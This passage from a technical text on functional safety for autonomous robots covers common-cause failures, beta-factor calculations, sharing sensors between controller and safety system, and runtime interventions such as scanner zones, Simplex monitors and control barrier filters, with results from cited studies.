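| Communications | Yes, with a dedicated wire on board; a second radio is harder | A few grams for the wire; 0.1 kg and 1 to 2 W for the radio |
| Means of stopping | Partly; a relay can cut the motors' power, but the wheels are common | 0.1 to 0.3 kg and a few watts for relays; about 1 kg for extra brakes |
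| Physical segregation | Partly | About 0.5 kg of housing and cable, and scarce space |
| Diversity of design | Yes | Two sets of spares and expertise |
| Separate design teams | Yes | Salaries |

A separate scanner, processor and relay together draw about 12 watts, so they would use a tenth of a 360 watt-hour battery on a three-hour mission. That drain is acceptable for many robots of this size, but not for a small drone or a crawler that has to fit inside a pipe.

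The battery is one of the easier parts to share, since a fail-passive robot stops when its battery runs out. A voltage surge is more dangerous because it could damage both processors and leave the relay closed, so the safety circuit needs its own fuse and regulator. The circuit needs its own battery only if the robot needs power to stay in its safe state.

However many sets of brakes a robot has, they all act through the same tyres on the same floor, so a loss of grip weakens them all. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a car that detects a fault in its steering and brakes to a stop. On a slippery road, the condition that upset the steering also weakens the braking, and the car may crash even though its fallback worked as designed. A wet floor has the same effect on a robot. Designers can allow for this by assuming a longer stopping distance.

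Physical segregation is also limited on a machine 60 centimetres long. Engineers can put the two processors in separate housings at opposite ends, but a single fall or the radiation in many nuclear rooms can still break both. The IEC text's list of questions for process plants includes whether the material that plugs a relief valve could also plug the safety system's sensors. The equivalent on a robot is dust that settles on every lens and scanner window at once.

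People can also introduce the same fault into both systems. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017) prefers separate engineers for control and safety, with separate documents and test procedures. A robotics company with four engineers will find this hard. If one of them measures the braking distance on a dry floor and everyone uses the figure, the controller and the safety system will both brake too late on a wet floor, however different their circuits are.

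### Two channels and the beta factor

*Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), which deals with digital control systems in nuclear plants, divides a common-cause failure into a cause and a coupling factor, which is whatever lets the cause reach more than one part. For example, damp might be the cause and a shared housing the coupling factor. Engineers can seldom eliminate damp, but they can put the parts in separate housings.

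The effect on the numbers is large. Suppose the tank has two of the channels described earlier, either of which can shut off the flow, with the same failure rate λ and the same interval T of a year between proof tests. If they are independent, the probability that both have failed at a time t after a test is about (λt)². The average over the whole interval is

(λT)² / 3 = (4.38 × 10⁻³)² / 3 ≈ 6.4 × 10⁻⁶.

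(Squaring the single-channel average of 2.2 × 10⁻³ would give 4.8 × 10⁻⁶. That is too low, because both channels are most likely to be dead at the same time, just before the test.)

The beta factor, β, is the share of a channel's failures that come from events that disable both channels. With a β of 10 per cent, such events arrive at a rate of 0.1λ, and they affect the pair as if it were a single channel:

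βλT / 2 = 0.1 × 2.19 × 10⁻³ ≈ 2.2 × 10⁻⁴.

The other 90 per cent of failures are independent and add (0.9λT)² / 3, or about 5 × 10⁻⁶. The total is about 2.2 × 10⁻⁴, almost all of it from common causes. That is about 35 times higher than for two fully independent channels.

| β | Probability that both channels fail on demand | Improvement over one channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 340 times |
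| 1% | 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 78 times |
| 5% | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 19 times |
| 10% | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 10 times |
| 20% | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 times |
| 50% | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 2 times |

A second channel can therefore improve on the first by a factor of at most about 1/β. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), the beta factor is still the default model of common-cause failure in standards such as IEC 61508. Well-designed equipment typically has a β of 1 to 10 per cent, and the figure rises when the channels share their surroundings, design or maintenance. The paper uses 20 per cent for poorly separated channels. Two channels a hand's width apart on a robot could easily have a β that high, and moving them apart would then help more than adding a third. Two copies of one program with the same inputs have a β of 100 per cent for software faults.

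Similar reasoning applies to a controller and the safety system that guards against it. The tank's controller failed 0.2 times a year, and its single switch failed on 2.2 × 10⁻³ of demands. If just 1 in 100 of the controller's failures also disabled the switch, there would be

0.2 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0022) ≈ 2.4 × 10⁻³ overflows a year,

which is more than twice what the company was willing to tolerate.

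### One lidar for both

A lidar, which measures distances with a scanning laser, is often the most expensive sensor on a robot, so designers are tempted to use one for both navigation and safety. Suppose a robot meets 100 obstacles an hour. Its controller steers round 95 of them, and the safety function must stop it for the other 5. If the safety system has its own lidar, which misses 1 obstacle in 10,000, those misses lead to accidents almost only among the 5, and the robot has about 4.4 accidents a year, as calculated earlier.

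With one shared lidar, the controller does not steer round an obstacle that the lidar misses, and the safety function does not stop for it. All 100 obstacles an hour now count, which gives 876,000 × 10⁻⁴, or about 88 accidents a year. Better software cannot reduce this figure, because even a safety program proven to stop the robot whenever the scan contains a nearby obstacle cannot detect one that is missing from the scan.

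IEC 61511 requires an analysis before the two systems share a device, and that analysis is needed here because a lidar failure would itself create a demand on the safety system. For the tank, every dangerous failure of a shared gauge would cause an overflow, so the gauge could fail dangerously at most once in 1,000 years, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour. That is less than a quarter of the failure rate of the whole switch channel. The 2003 IEC text lists sensors and valves as the devices designers most often consider sharing. The contents list of the later edition still includes a clause on preventing common-cause failures.

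Two different algorithms that work from one lidar can both miss a clean glass screen, because the laser passes through the glass and returns from the wall behind it, leaving little or no trace of the glass in the data. Adding a camera may not help much, since it also relies on light. An ultrasonic sensor or a contact switch does respond to glass. When choosing a second sensor, designers should therefore check which obstacles both sensors would miss.

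*Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) describes a learned monitor that takes the same inputs as the component it checks and predicts how risky that component's output is. Such a monitor may detect that a classifier has misjudged a clear image, but because it shares those inputs, it cannot recover information missing from the image.

*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues that a driverless vehicle can have several kinds of sensor with overlapping views and still have no independence between them, because its software needs all of them to build one picture of the road. It recommends two complete channels, each able to drive the vehicle safely alone. An inspection robot's second channel can be much simpler, because it only has to detect an obstacle in time to stop. For the more ambitious version of their pond boat, Anderson and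 Dennis pair the learned image classifier with a conventional sensor, either ultrasonic or lidar. Both the classifier and the conventional sensor can trigger the avoidance manoeuvre on their own, but the safety claim depends only on the conventional sensor.

A shared map can undo the benefit of separate sensors. If the safety system has to keep the robot out of a zone and the surveyor mapped its boundary a metre out of place, the controller will plan a route through the real zone, and the safety system, using the same map, will allow it. Stops that rely on live measurements avoid this problem. When Benjumea and colleagues moved obstacles away from their mapped positions in the laboratory, the robot still stopped for them every time. Zones with no physical edge need another reference, such as a magnetic strip on the floor.

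### A stop command that passes through the controller's computer

Separate sensors and software are of little use if the stop command depends on the computer that has failed. Ding and colleagues faced this problem with their humanoid. A certified safety computer outside the robot sends the stop command over a certified wireless protocol. Software on the robot's ordinary Linux computer receives the command and tells the balancing program to bring the robot to a standstill. That computer has no safety rating, so the safety claim covers the command only until it reaches the computer.

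The designers protected the link with a watchdog, a timer that orders a stop if messages cease. They broke the connection in four ways, three times each, and the robot came to a stable standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. This is good evidence that the watchdog handles lost messages, but none of the four faults disabled the robot's own computer, which would remove motion control and the ability to stop the robot at the same time.

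A wheeled robot can avoid the problem with a relay wired directly to the motor supply. Where the wiring makes this impossible, designers can make the motors require a permission signal several times a second, so that a crashed program or a cut cable stops the robot. If the safety system instead sends a message only when the robot has to stop, a broken link looks the same as a clear path. The Safe-ROS prototype, which shares its lidar and computer with the controller, uses this second method.

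### An attack that reaches both

The calculations above cover only accidental failures, which rarely coincide unless they have a common cause. Attackers have good reason to disable both systems at once, and no failure rate describes how often they will succeed. The 61508 Association warns that security risks grow as control and safety become more integrated, and cites shared networks and shared engineering workstations as difficulties.

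On many robots, the safety program shares a network with the navigation software and receives updates through the same radio. An intruder who controlled that network could shorten the stopping distance, send false "path clear" messages or replace the safety program. The IEC test of independence covers access to programming as well as failure, so it applies to such an intrusion.

The defences add almost no weight. The safety processor can have no radio and accept new software only through a socket inside the casing. It can send data to the controller without accepting any from it. A circuit of switches and relays has no program to alter. The drawback is that someone has to open the robot to correct a fault or change a limit.

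An intruder who controls only the ordinary computer can still choose which demands the safety system faces, for instance by driving the robot at full speed towards the thinnest cable in the room. Tests based on the controller's normal behaviour do not cover such attacks, so designers have to make the classical assumption that the controller may command any motion.

### When sharing is acceptable

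The 61508 Association describes four ways to arrange control and safety logic in process plants. "Air-gapped" systems have no connection, "interfaced" systems exchange data over a simple link, "integrated" systems share a network, and "common" systems run control and safety in one controller. All four are available with third-party certification to the second edition of IEC 61508. In a common system, the manufacturer has to establish the independence of control and safety within the controller, for example by using separate and different processors. In 2017 the association found that integrated systems were becoming more prevalent, while common systems were still few. It judged that common systems could have advantages but might need significant extra technical and organisational measures.

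The case for sharing equipment between the control and safety systems is stronger on a robot than in a refinery. Every kilogram of safety equipment shortens the mission or displaces an instrument, and every extra part can cause a false stop. The robot may also have only one place with an unobstructed view, so a second lidar would have a worse view than the first. A single good sensor, with diagnostics that stop the robot when the readings become implausible, may be safer than two poor ones.

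Whether a safety system can share a part with the rest of the robot depends on what happens when that part fails. A shared battery or permission signal can be acceptable because losing it stops the robot. It is much harder to justify sharing a lidar or a map, because a missed obstacle or a map error leaves the robot moving with nothing to stop it. Designers can also add a stop that uses shared equipment but leave it out of the safety argument. Ding and colleagues did this with the humanoid's own lidar, which stops the robot for obstacles, because nobody has established that it is independent.

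### Controllers that adapt to their safety system

A learned controller and a safety system can become dependent on each other without sharing any equipment. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) simulated a car with a learned controller and a separate monitor, which had its own lidar, used no machine learning, and braked when a crash was near. The researchers saved the controller at five stages of training and tested each version on 2,400 trips, with and without the monitor. They measured the monitor's coverage, the share of the controller's crashes that it prevented.

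In the scenarios with extra traffic, the results for the second and fifth versions were as follows.

| | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Monitor's coverage | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.17 | 0.20 |

More training made the controller 26 per cent safer but the whole car 18 per cent more dangerous. The monitor was the same, but the mix of demands on it had changed, and it failed on a larger share of them. Reusing the coverage measured on the second version would have underestimated the fifth version's crash rate by 39 per cent, averaged over all traffic conditions.

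The simulated car was very immature and crashed every few kilometres. Terrosi and colleagues say their result shows only that the effect can occur, but that is reason enough to test the two together after every round of training.

The dependence can become much stronger if the safety system runs while the controller learns. In reinforcement learning, a controller tries actions and receives rewards for good results. This trial and error would damage a real robot, so researchers often add a safety filter, a program that replaces each unsafe action with a nearby safe one. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig warn in *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) that the controller "may grow dependent on the safety filter".

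*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) explains how a controller trained with a safety filter can come to depend on it. If the controller proposes driving straight at a wall and the filter turns the robot aside, the training method credits the proposal with the good result. The filter also keeps the robot out of near-collisions, so the controller gets no experience of escaping from them. In simulations with three robots and four obstacles, controllers trained this way by a standard method collided in 98.3 per cent of episodes once the researchers removed the filter.

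Other experiments suggest the training rewards account for most of the difference. In *CBF-RL* (2025), a simulated robot had to reach a goal among obstacles. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues had a simulated drone follow a figure of eight, with a maximum score of 250. Both studies compared training with different penalties for actions the filter had to correct.

| Task and training | Filter on | Filter off |
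|---|---|---|
| Obstacle course, no penalty | 98.8% success | 38.7% success |
| Obstacle course, with penalty | 99.0% success | 92.7% success |
| Drone, small penalty | Score of 212.6 | Score of 11.2 |
| Drone, penalty 100 times larger | Score of 210.7 | Score of 210.7 |

On the obstacle course, a controller trained with neither filter nor penalty succeeded 51.4 per cent of the time. The controller trained with the filter but no penalty did worse than that when it ran without the filter.

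A penalty also reduces the number of demands on the filter. In *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026), further training with a filter and a penalty cut the share of actions that the filter had to change, from 13.7 to 6.1 per cent. But the filter is still needed, because all the drone controllers sometimes broke their limits with it off. In *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (2026), controllers trained with safety rewards were tested among 20 obstacles and collided in 15.6 per cent of runs without a filter and 9.8 per cent with one.

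Gadipudi and colleagues instead trained controllers only on the actions that the robots carried out, and also trained them to copy the filter's response to thousands of artificial near-collisions. With the filter removed, the controllers that used local sensing had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes. The protection weakened outside the training conditions. When the researchers raised the number of robots from 3 to 16, collisions occurred in 7 per cent of episodes.

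Some researchers see no harm in the dependence. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a controller trained with a perfect filter, one that intervenes only when necessary, can reach the best performance that safety allows. The controller does not have to learn what is safe, as long as the same filter stays on during use. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes training robots to "cooperate with the filter" by choosing tactics that avoid unnecessary corrections.

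Functional safety assumes that any component can fail, so it cannot accept the proof's assumption that the filter never does. If a controller has come to depend on the filter, a filter failure removes the robot's protection and makes the controller behave badly at the same moment. Independence is supposed to prevent a single fault from causing both.

Developers can find out which kind of controller they have by switching off the safety function in simulation and counting the accidents. They can also train with a stricter filter than the one on the finished robot, so the controller learns to stop or turn well before the real safety function would have to act.

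## What can a safety system do about a dangerous choice?

When a robot is about to do something dangerous, its safety system can cut the power, slow the robot down, switch it to a simpler controller, change the command or steer the robot away. Cutting the power needs only a switch and a relay. The other interventions let the robot do more of its work, but they depend on more measurements and more software, and somebody has to justify all of it.

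### Whiskers and a relay

Anderson and Dennis call the whisker guard on their pond boat Method 1. When something touches a whisker, a switch and a relay cut power to the propellers, and the boat drifts to a halt. The guard only has to detect contact; it doesn't measure distance or run a program.

The guard acts only on contact, so the whiskers have to be longer than the robot's stopping distance. Suppose a wheeled robot has 10 cm whiskers, a relay that opens in 0.05 seconds, and brakes that slow it by 1 m/s every second. At speed v it needs 0.05v + v²/2 metres to stop, which is 10 cm at 0.4 m/s. At 0.8 m/s it needs 36 cm, so its body would hit the obstacle at about 0.7 m/s. A boat needs longer whiskers or a lower speed, because water slows it only gently.

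The guard can therefore guarantee a harmless contact only if something else limits the speed. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) describes safety tests of a public library robot whose safety-rated devices included a bumper. Testers drove the robot into instruments that compress like human tissue. Its target speed in autonomous mode was 0.3 m/s. It moved faster when a person drove it remotely, and the impact force in that mode exceeded the acceptable level. A speed limit built into the motor drive would have applied to both modes.

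The robot loses a lot of working time because every touch stops it, and somebody then has to check it and restore the power. If that takes two minutes, a robot that stops five times an hour loses a sixth of its working time. The guard also leaves the robot against the obstacle, and whether that is safe depends on the task. Anderson and Dennis are reasonably certain that operators could use Method 1 now, but they accept that it gives up some of the benefits of autonomy.

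### A stop zone that grows with speed

Driverless warehouse trucks detect people before touching them. According to TÜV Rheinland (2021), controlling these trucks safely depends on the brakes and especially on the system that detects people. The detection system is usually a safety-rated laser scanner, which sweeps a beam across a horizontal plane and compares each measured distance with the outline of a protective zone. If anything is inside the zone, the scanner triggers a stop.

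The zone has to cover the distance the truck travels while the scanner and brakes react, the braking distance, and a margin. The lengths below assume a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, braking at 1 m/s² and a margin of 0.2 metres.

| Speed | Travel during reaction | Braking distance | Zone length with margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.15 m | 0.13 m | 0.48 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.30 m | 0.50 m | 1.00 m |
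| 2 m/s | 0.60 m | 2.00 m | 2.80 m |

The scanner stores several zones, and the safety system selects one based on the measured speed of the wheels. A fixed zone of 2.8 metres would stop the truck at every shelf it passed slowly, and a fixed zone of half a metre would be too short for it to stop in time at full speed.

This makes the speed sensor part of the safety function. If it read half the true speed, a truck travelling at 2 m/s would use the 1-metre zone and hit the obstacle at about 1.8 m/s. The standard for these trucks, ISO 3691-4, has separate requirements for detecting excessive speed and detecting people in the truck's path. Its current edition, ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), adds the term "active detection field". Pilz notes that this edition sets out when a truck may travel faster in restricted zones, which requires a detailed hazard analysis and additional protective measures.

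The table assumes that the obstacle stands still. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) gives a formula for a robot arm that also allows for a person walking towards it:

zone length = person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's speed × reaction time + braking distance + margins.

The margins include an allowance for errors in the measured positions of the robot and the person. A truck moving at 2 m/s takes 2.3 seconds to react and brake, and a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 3.7 metres in that time. Adding this distance extends the zone from 2.8 to about 6.5 metres.

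The manufacturing system recalculated this distance ten times a second for each part of the arm. Production took 11 per cent longer than without safety interventions, but was still faster than with a conventional scheme that slowed the arm according to distance. Delays can be longer on busy sites. *A Digital Twin Approach for Adaptive Compliance in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) warns that warehouse robots surrounded by many workers may slow down so often that their deliveries are late.

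Many installations add an outer warning zone in which the robot slows before it has to stop. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells in which the permitted speed falls linearly from full speed at the outer boundary to zero at the inner one. If the boundaries are at 1.5 and 0.5 metres, the robot may move at half speed when a person is 1 metre away. This linear rule was sufficient, and safety assessors can follow it during acceptance tests, though a more elaborate curve might save some time.

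If the brakes work and the floor grips, a scanner system can guarantee that the robot stops short of any stationary object the scanner detects. It does not protect a cable below the beam or a pipe above it. The robot can work close to objects, but only slowly. With the figures in the table, an inspection robot that must come within 0.3 metres of a pipe can approach it at no more than 0.24 m/s.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

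A safety system can also let another program take over the driving, an arrangement called the Simplex architecture. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich et al., 2026) traces it to Lui Sha's 2001 article "Using simplicity to control complexity". Engineers first used the architecture to try out new controllers on safety-critical equipment.

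The learned controller normally drives the robot while a monitor checks the robot's state. If the monitor detects that the next command could lead to danger, it switches to a backup controller that is simple enough to analyse. The monitor switches back to the learned controller once the robot is well clear of danger. A scanner with a stop zone works similarly, except that its backup can only brake.

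The monitor needs a definition of the recoverable region, which is the set of states from which the backup can still keep the robot within its limits. If a robot is heading for a wall at speed v and its brakes slow it by 1 m/s every second, its state is recoverable when the distance to the wall is greater than v²/2. At 1 m/s, that distance is half a metre. If the robot is 0.4 metres away at that speed, it has not yet hit anything, but the backup can no longer prevent the collision.

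Switching at half a metre would also be too late, because the monitor checks only at intervals. If it checks every 0.05 seconds and the learned controller can accelerate at 1 m/s² in between, the robot could be 5 cm closer by the next check and need 5 cm more to stop, so the monitor has to switch at about 0.6 metres. In general, the monitor should allow a command only if carrying it out would leave the robot in the recoverable region.

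For most machines the boundary has no simple formula. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) used a small neural network to balance a pole on a rotating arm. The state consists of two angles and their rates of change. The researchers calculated an ellipsoid that should fit inside the region from which the backup can recover, and an index that is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the ellipsoid's surface. The monitor switches to the backup when the index reaches 1 and switches back only when it falls below 0.1, which keeps the two controllers from alternating rapidly.

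Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor should predict the state one step ahead, but they omitted this because computing time was limited and the ellipsoid was probably much smaller than the true region of recoverable states. They checked points on the ellipsoid's surface while varying the model's parameters by 5 per cent, and every point was recoverable. The monitor also switches to the backup if the neural network's answer is late. This check was needed even on a laboratory bench, where the slowest answer took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available.

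#### Results on two wheeled robots

Nesti and colleagues also built a rover that drives along corridors, controlled by a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. One computer board runs two isolated systems, one for the network and the other for the monitor and the backup. Only the second system is connected to the lidar and the motors. As obstacles get closer, the backup limits the speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and finally stops the rover until an operator acknowledges the stop.

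When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor issued a stop command within 100 milliseconds, the time between lidar scans. They also simulated an attacker who doubled the network's speed commands. The monitor limited the speed near the walls, and the rover finished the course without an emergency stop. These demonstrations did not measure an accident rate. The researchers also shrank the zones at the rover's sides, because full-sized zones would have caused many false stops in a corridor two metres wide. They justified this partly by the network's top speed of 1 m/s, but the simulated attack removed that limit.

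Jäger and colleagues give more detailed results for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of a planned path. The backup is a conventional path-following program that steers towards a point further along the path. To find its recoverable region, they divided all combinations of sideways error and heading error into cells. For each cell, they calculated an envelope containing every course the robot could take in the next 3.5 seconds. They accepted the cell if the whole envelope stayed within 1 metre of the path and ended in a small region where they had already proved the backup stable. Otherwise, they split the cell and tried again. This took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each version of the backup, with separate results for different path curvatures.

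On the robot, the monitor only has to predict the next state and look up whether its cell is acceptable. This took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 milliseconds at worst, in a 50-millisecond control cycle.

Predicting one cycle ahead always kept the robot within the 1-metre limit in 4,000 idealised simulations with deliberate steering faults, but it did not always do so on the real robot. The researchers repeated the tests on circular paths, again with deliberate faults, and varied how far ahead the monitor predicted. The table combines their results for three path curvatures and three arrangements of backup controllers.

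| Cycles predicted | Time ahead | Backup interventions | Breaches of the 1 m limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 5 | 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 10 | 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 15 | 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

The recoverable region had been calculated correctly for the model, but the model left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. Predicting further ahead made the monitor switch early enough to compensate for these effects, and the researchers found by experiment how far ahead it had to predict. There were seventy interventions without a breach. If they were independent, we can be 95 per cent confident that the system fails on at most about 4 per cent of demands, which is within the band for SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level.

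Jäger and colleagues then trained a neural network to imitate a human driver and let it drive the robot around an urban test track. The backup intervened three times in three runs, never for much more than a second, and the largest deviation was 0.41 metres. The monitor looked 12 cycles ahead, a setting between one that had failed on the circular paths and one that had worked. The learned controller triggered the backup far less often than the injected faults had.

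Simplex interrupts little of the robot's work when the learned controller behaves well, but it needs more information than a scanner does. The delivery robot's monitor needs the robot's position, its heading and the shape of the path ahead. It protects only against leaving the path, so protecting a pedestrian standing on the path requires a different safety function. Switching can also prevent the robot from doing its task. In an example from *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), a switching filter stopped a robot arm from spilling the contents of a bag, but also stopped it from lifting the bag.

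### Correcting each command

A control barrier function allows smaller corrections. It is a quantity h, calculated from the robot's state, that is positive while the robot is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. A filter allows only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where the gain α, in units of "per second", sets how fast the robot may approach the limit. Far from the limit, h may fall quickly. At the limit it may not fall at all. If the controller's command meets the condition, the filter passes it on unchanged. If not, the filter sends the closest command that does.

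Suppose a robot is driving straight at an obstacle 1.1 metres away and has to stay at least 0.5 metres from it. The barrier function is h = d − 0.5, where d is the distance. When the robot approaches at speed v, h falls at the rate v, so the condition becomes

v ≤ α(d − 0.5) = 1 × (1.1 − 0.5) = 0.6 m/s

for a gain of 1 per second. If the controller asks for 0.4 m/s, it gets 0.4. If it asks for 1 m/s, it gets 0.6. By the time the robot is 0.8 metres away, the cap has fallen to 0.3 m/s. A controller that keeps asking for full speed therefore brings the robot ever more slowly towards the half-metre limit without crossing it.

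The gain must be low enough for the brakes to slow the robot as fast as the speed cap falls. To follow the cap from 1.1 metres, the robot must decelerate at α² × 0.6, or 0.6 m/s² with a gain of 1. A gain of 2 would allow 1.2 m/s at the same distance but require braking at 2.4 m/s². If the brakes can decelerate the robot at only 1 m/s², it will cross the limit even though the filter approved every command.

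An approaching obstacle lowers the cap by its own speed. If the obstacle approaches at 0.2 m/s, the cap falls from 0.6 m/s to 0.4 m/s. If a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the cap is −1 m/s, so the robot has to reverse at 1 m/s or faster. If a wall blocks its way back, no command is permitted, and the designers must have decided in advance what the robot should do.

The advantage over a stop is clearest when the robot can move in more than one direction. The condition limits only the part of the motion toward the obstacle, so a robot approaching at an angle can move past it and continue its task.

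#### A filter on a robot arm

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) applies such a filter to a small robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model. At the start of each run, a second model names the object the arm must not touch. The system locates the object with a depth camera, encloses it in an ellipsoid and tracks it in the video. Five more ellipsoids cover the gripper, wrist and forearm. The filter adjusts the vision-language-action model's commands to keep the arm's ellipsoids away from the object's. This adjustment takes about 2 milliseconds of each 50-millisecond cycle.

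The arm performed each of four tasks, such as putting a sugar cube in a cup, four times with the filter and four times without it. A bottle or box obstructed its path.

| | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the arm touched the obstacle | 11 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
| Runs in which it completed the task | 13 of 16 | 11 of 16 |

The filter clearly helped, although the robot completed two fewer tasks with it. But if about 11 runs needed protection, the filter failed in roughly a quarter of them, and even SIL 1 allows at most one failure in ten demands. The mathematical guarantee assumes that the obstacle is still, that its position and shape are known exactly, and that a permitted command always exists. When none exists, the prototype carries out the unfiltered command. A safety function would instead need to bring the arm to a safe state.

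In larger simulations with six patterns of obstacle movement, the filter cut the share of runs with a collision from 66 to 27 per cent and left task completion almost unchanged. In one pattern, 46 per cent of runs had a collision without the filter and 22 per cent with it. Giving the filter the exact shape and motion of the obstacle lowered the collision rate only to 18 per cent, so better cameras would not have prevented most of the remaining collisions. In 6 of 624 runs, the system named the wrong object and guarded that instead. With stationary obstacles, the share of runs in which the arm avoided the obstacle but failed to finish the task rose from 1.5 to 22 per cent.

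*Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that reads signals inside the vision-language-action model to find out which object the arm is reaching for. It treats everything else as an obstacle, so nobody has to name the obstacles. If it finds no safe command, it orders an emergency stop. The filter was tested only in simulation. When obstacles moved, the arm collided in an average of 27 per cent of runs across four groups of tasks, compared with 71 per cent for a filter that located the obstacle only at the start. But the new filter depends on the model it is supposed to guard, so if the model reaches for the wrong object, the filter may stop protecting that object.

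The filter took an average of 49 of the 50 milliseconds available, on a workstation with two large graphics processors. Perception took most of that time, and the barrier calculation took 11 milliseconds. A cycle only slightly slower than average would miss the deadline.

Jäger and colleagues list further weaknesses. Near the limit, small measurement errors can switch the correction on and off rapidly, which wears out the motors. For complicated machines, the search for the nearest safe command may take too long or find nothing. There is still no general way to construct a valid barrier function for a machine with limited braking and steering.

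Legged robots are especially difficult because their motion depends on where each foot lands. *Shield-Loco* (Shirwatkar, Sanokowski et al., 2026) predicts a four-legged robot's motion with a full physics simulator and changes its planned footsteps if the simulation shows a collision. In simulated clutter, the robot made fewer contacts with obstacles than it did with a barrier function based on a simplified model of the robot. The method was also run on a real robot. It needs the positions and shapes of all obstacles in advance and a powerful desktop graphics processor, so it would be hard to run as an independent safety system on a small inspection robot.

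### Rules that steer away or retreat

A barrier filter stays close to the action the controller chose, so it doesn't help if the controller keeps driving into a dead end. In Method 2, the more ambitious design for the pond boat, Anderson and Dennis let a rule-based program choose a different action. The program repeatedly reads the sensors, finds a rule whose conditions hold, and carries out that rule's action. One rule might turn the boat left if there is an obstacle ahead and the left side is clear. Another might reverse it if both sides are blocked and the way back is open.

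The boat's learned image classifier and its conventional sensor form a one-out-of-two voting system, in which an alarm from either triggers a manoeuvre. If the classifier misses 1 obstacle in 100 and the sensor misses 1 in 10,000, the pair would miss only 1 in a million, provided the misses were independent. But because the safety claim depends only on the sensor, the safety case would have to use the sensor's miss rate of 1 in 10,000.

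The classifier can therefore only improve on the claimed detection rate, but its false alarms can often interrupt the boat's work. In a one-out-of-two system, either detector can trigger a manoeuvre, so their false alarms add up. If the sensor raises one false alarm every ten hours and the classifier raises two an hour, the boat makes 2.1 needless manoeuvres an hour, nearly all because of the classifier, which doesn't count towards the claimed detection rate. Requiring both detectors to agree would remove most of these false alarms, but the classifier could then block a correct warning from the sensor.

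Steering away takes more information than stopping. The program needs the obstacle's position, the directions that are free and a prediction of how the boat will respond, and an error in any of these can send the boat into something else. Retreating along the path the robot has just travelled takes less information, because that path was clear a moment ago. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a mine-inspection drone that retraces its path and lands after a failure such as a lost signal. The drone still has to determine its position without GPS, and somebody may have parked a vehicle behind it in the meantime.

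The program may also be too slow. Anderson and Dennis suggest guarding against this with a watchdog timer, which the program must keep resetting. If the program crashes or takes too long, the timer reaches zero and triggers a simple action, such as the full stop of Method 1. The timer should have its own clock and connection to the relay, so it still works if the computer fails.

The time limit depends on how far the robot can safely travel while nobody is in control. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (Pandey, Stevens and Liu, 2026) describes delivery vans that receive their routes by radio, with a watchdog that stops them if messages are more than 3 seconds late. This limit assumes that a van at 15 miles an hour takes 3 seconds to travel 10 metres, the range of its own sensors, but it takes only 1.5 seconds. If the van brakes at 4 m/s², stopping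 uses 5.6 of those 10 metres, so the limit should be about 0.65 seconds. The watchdog therefore gives less protection than its designers calculated, although the vans' separate emergency braking for obstacles makes the error less serious.

A watchdog detects only a missing or late response. It will miss a wrong steering command if the program gives it promptly and resets the timer on schedule. Anderson and Dennis would instead use mathematical proof to establish that the rules choose the right manoeuvre. They considered Method 2 feasible only in the medium term, because the available software tools were academic and unsuited to safety-critical use.

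### Simplicity against capability

The table compares the five interventions. The last column lists what a designer would have to justify to an assessor.

| Intervention | What it has to know | Work the robot can still do | What needs justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whiskers | Whether something is touching them | None until somebody resets it | Switches, relay, top speed |
| Speed-dependent zone | Distances and its own speed | Slow work near obstacles | Scanner, speed sensor, zone selection, brakes |
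| Simplex | Position, speed and a model of the robot | Limited work under the backup, then normal work | Monitor, backup, recoverable region |
| Barrier function | Position and motion of every hazard, and a model of the robot | Most work, with small detours | Perception, model, calculation and its timing |
| Rule-based avoidance | Direction of the hazard and which ways are free | Other routes to the same goal | Detection, rules, timing |

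Better performance also tends to require better sensing. In *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026), a learned filter for a humanoid robot had the fewest collisions when it used both a camera and a lidar. But each extra sensor can fail, and the software that combines the sensors' data needs its own justification. Nesti and colleagues found that dividing the sensors and processors of even their fairly simple rover between the two isolated systems took specialist skills and repeated redesign.

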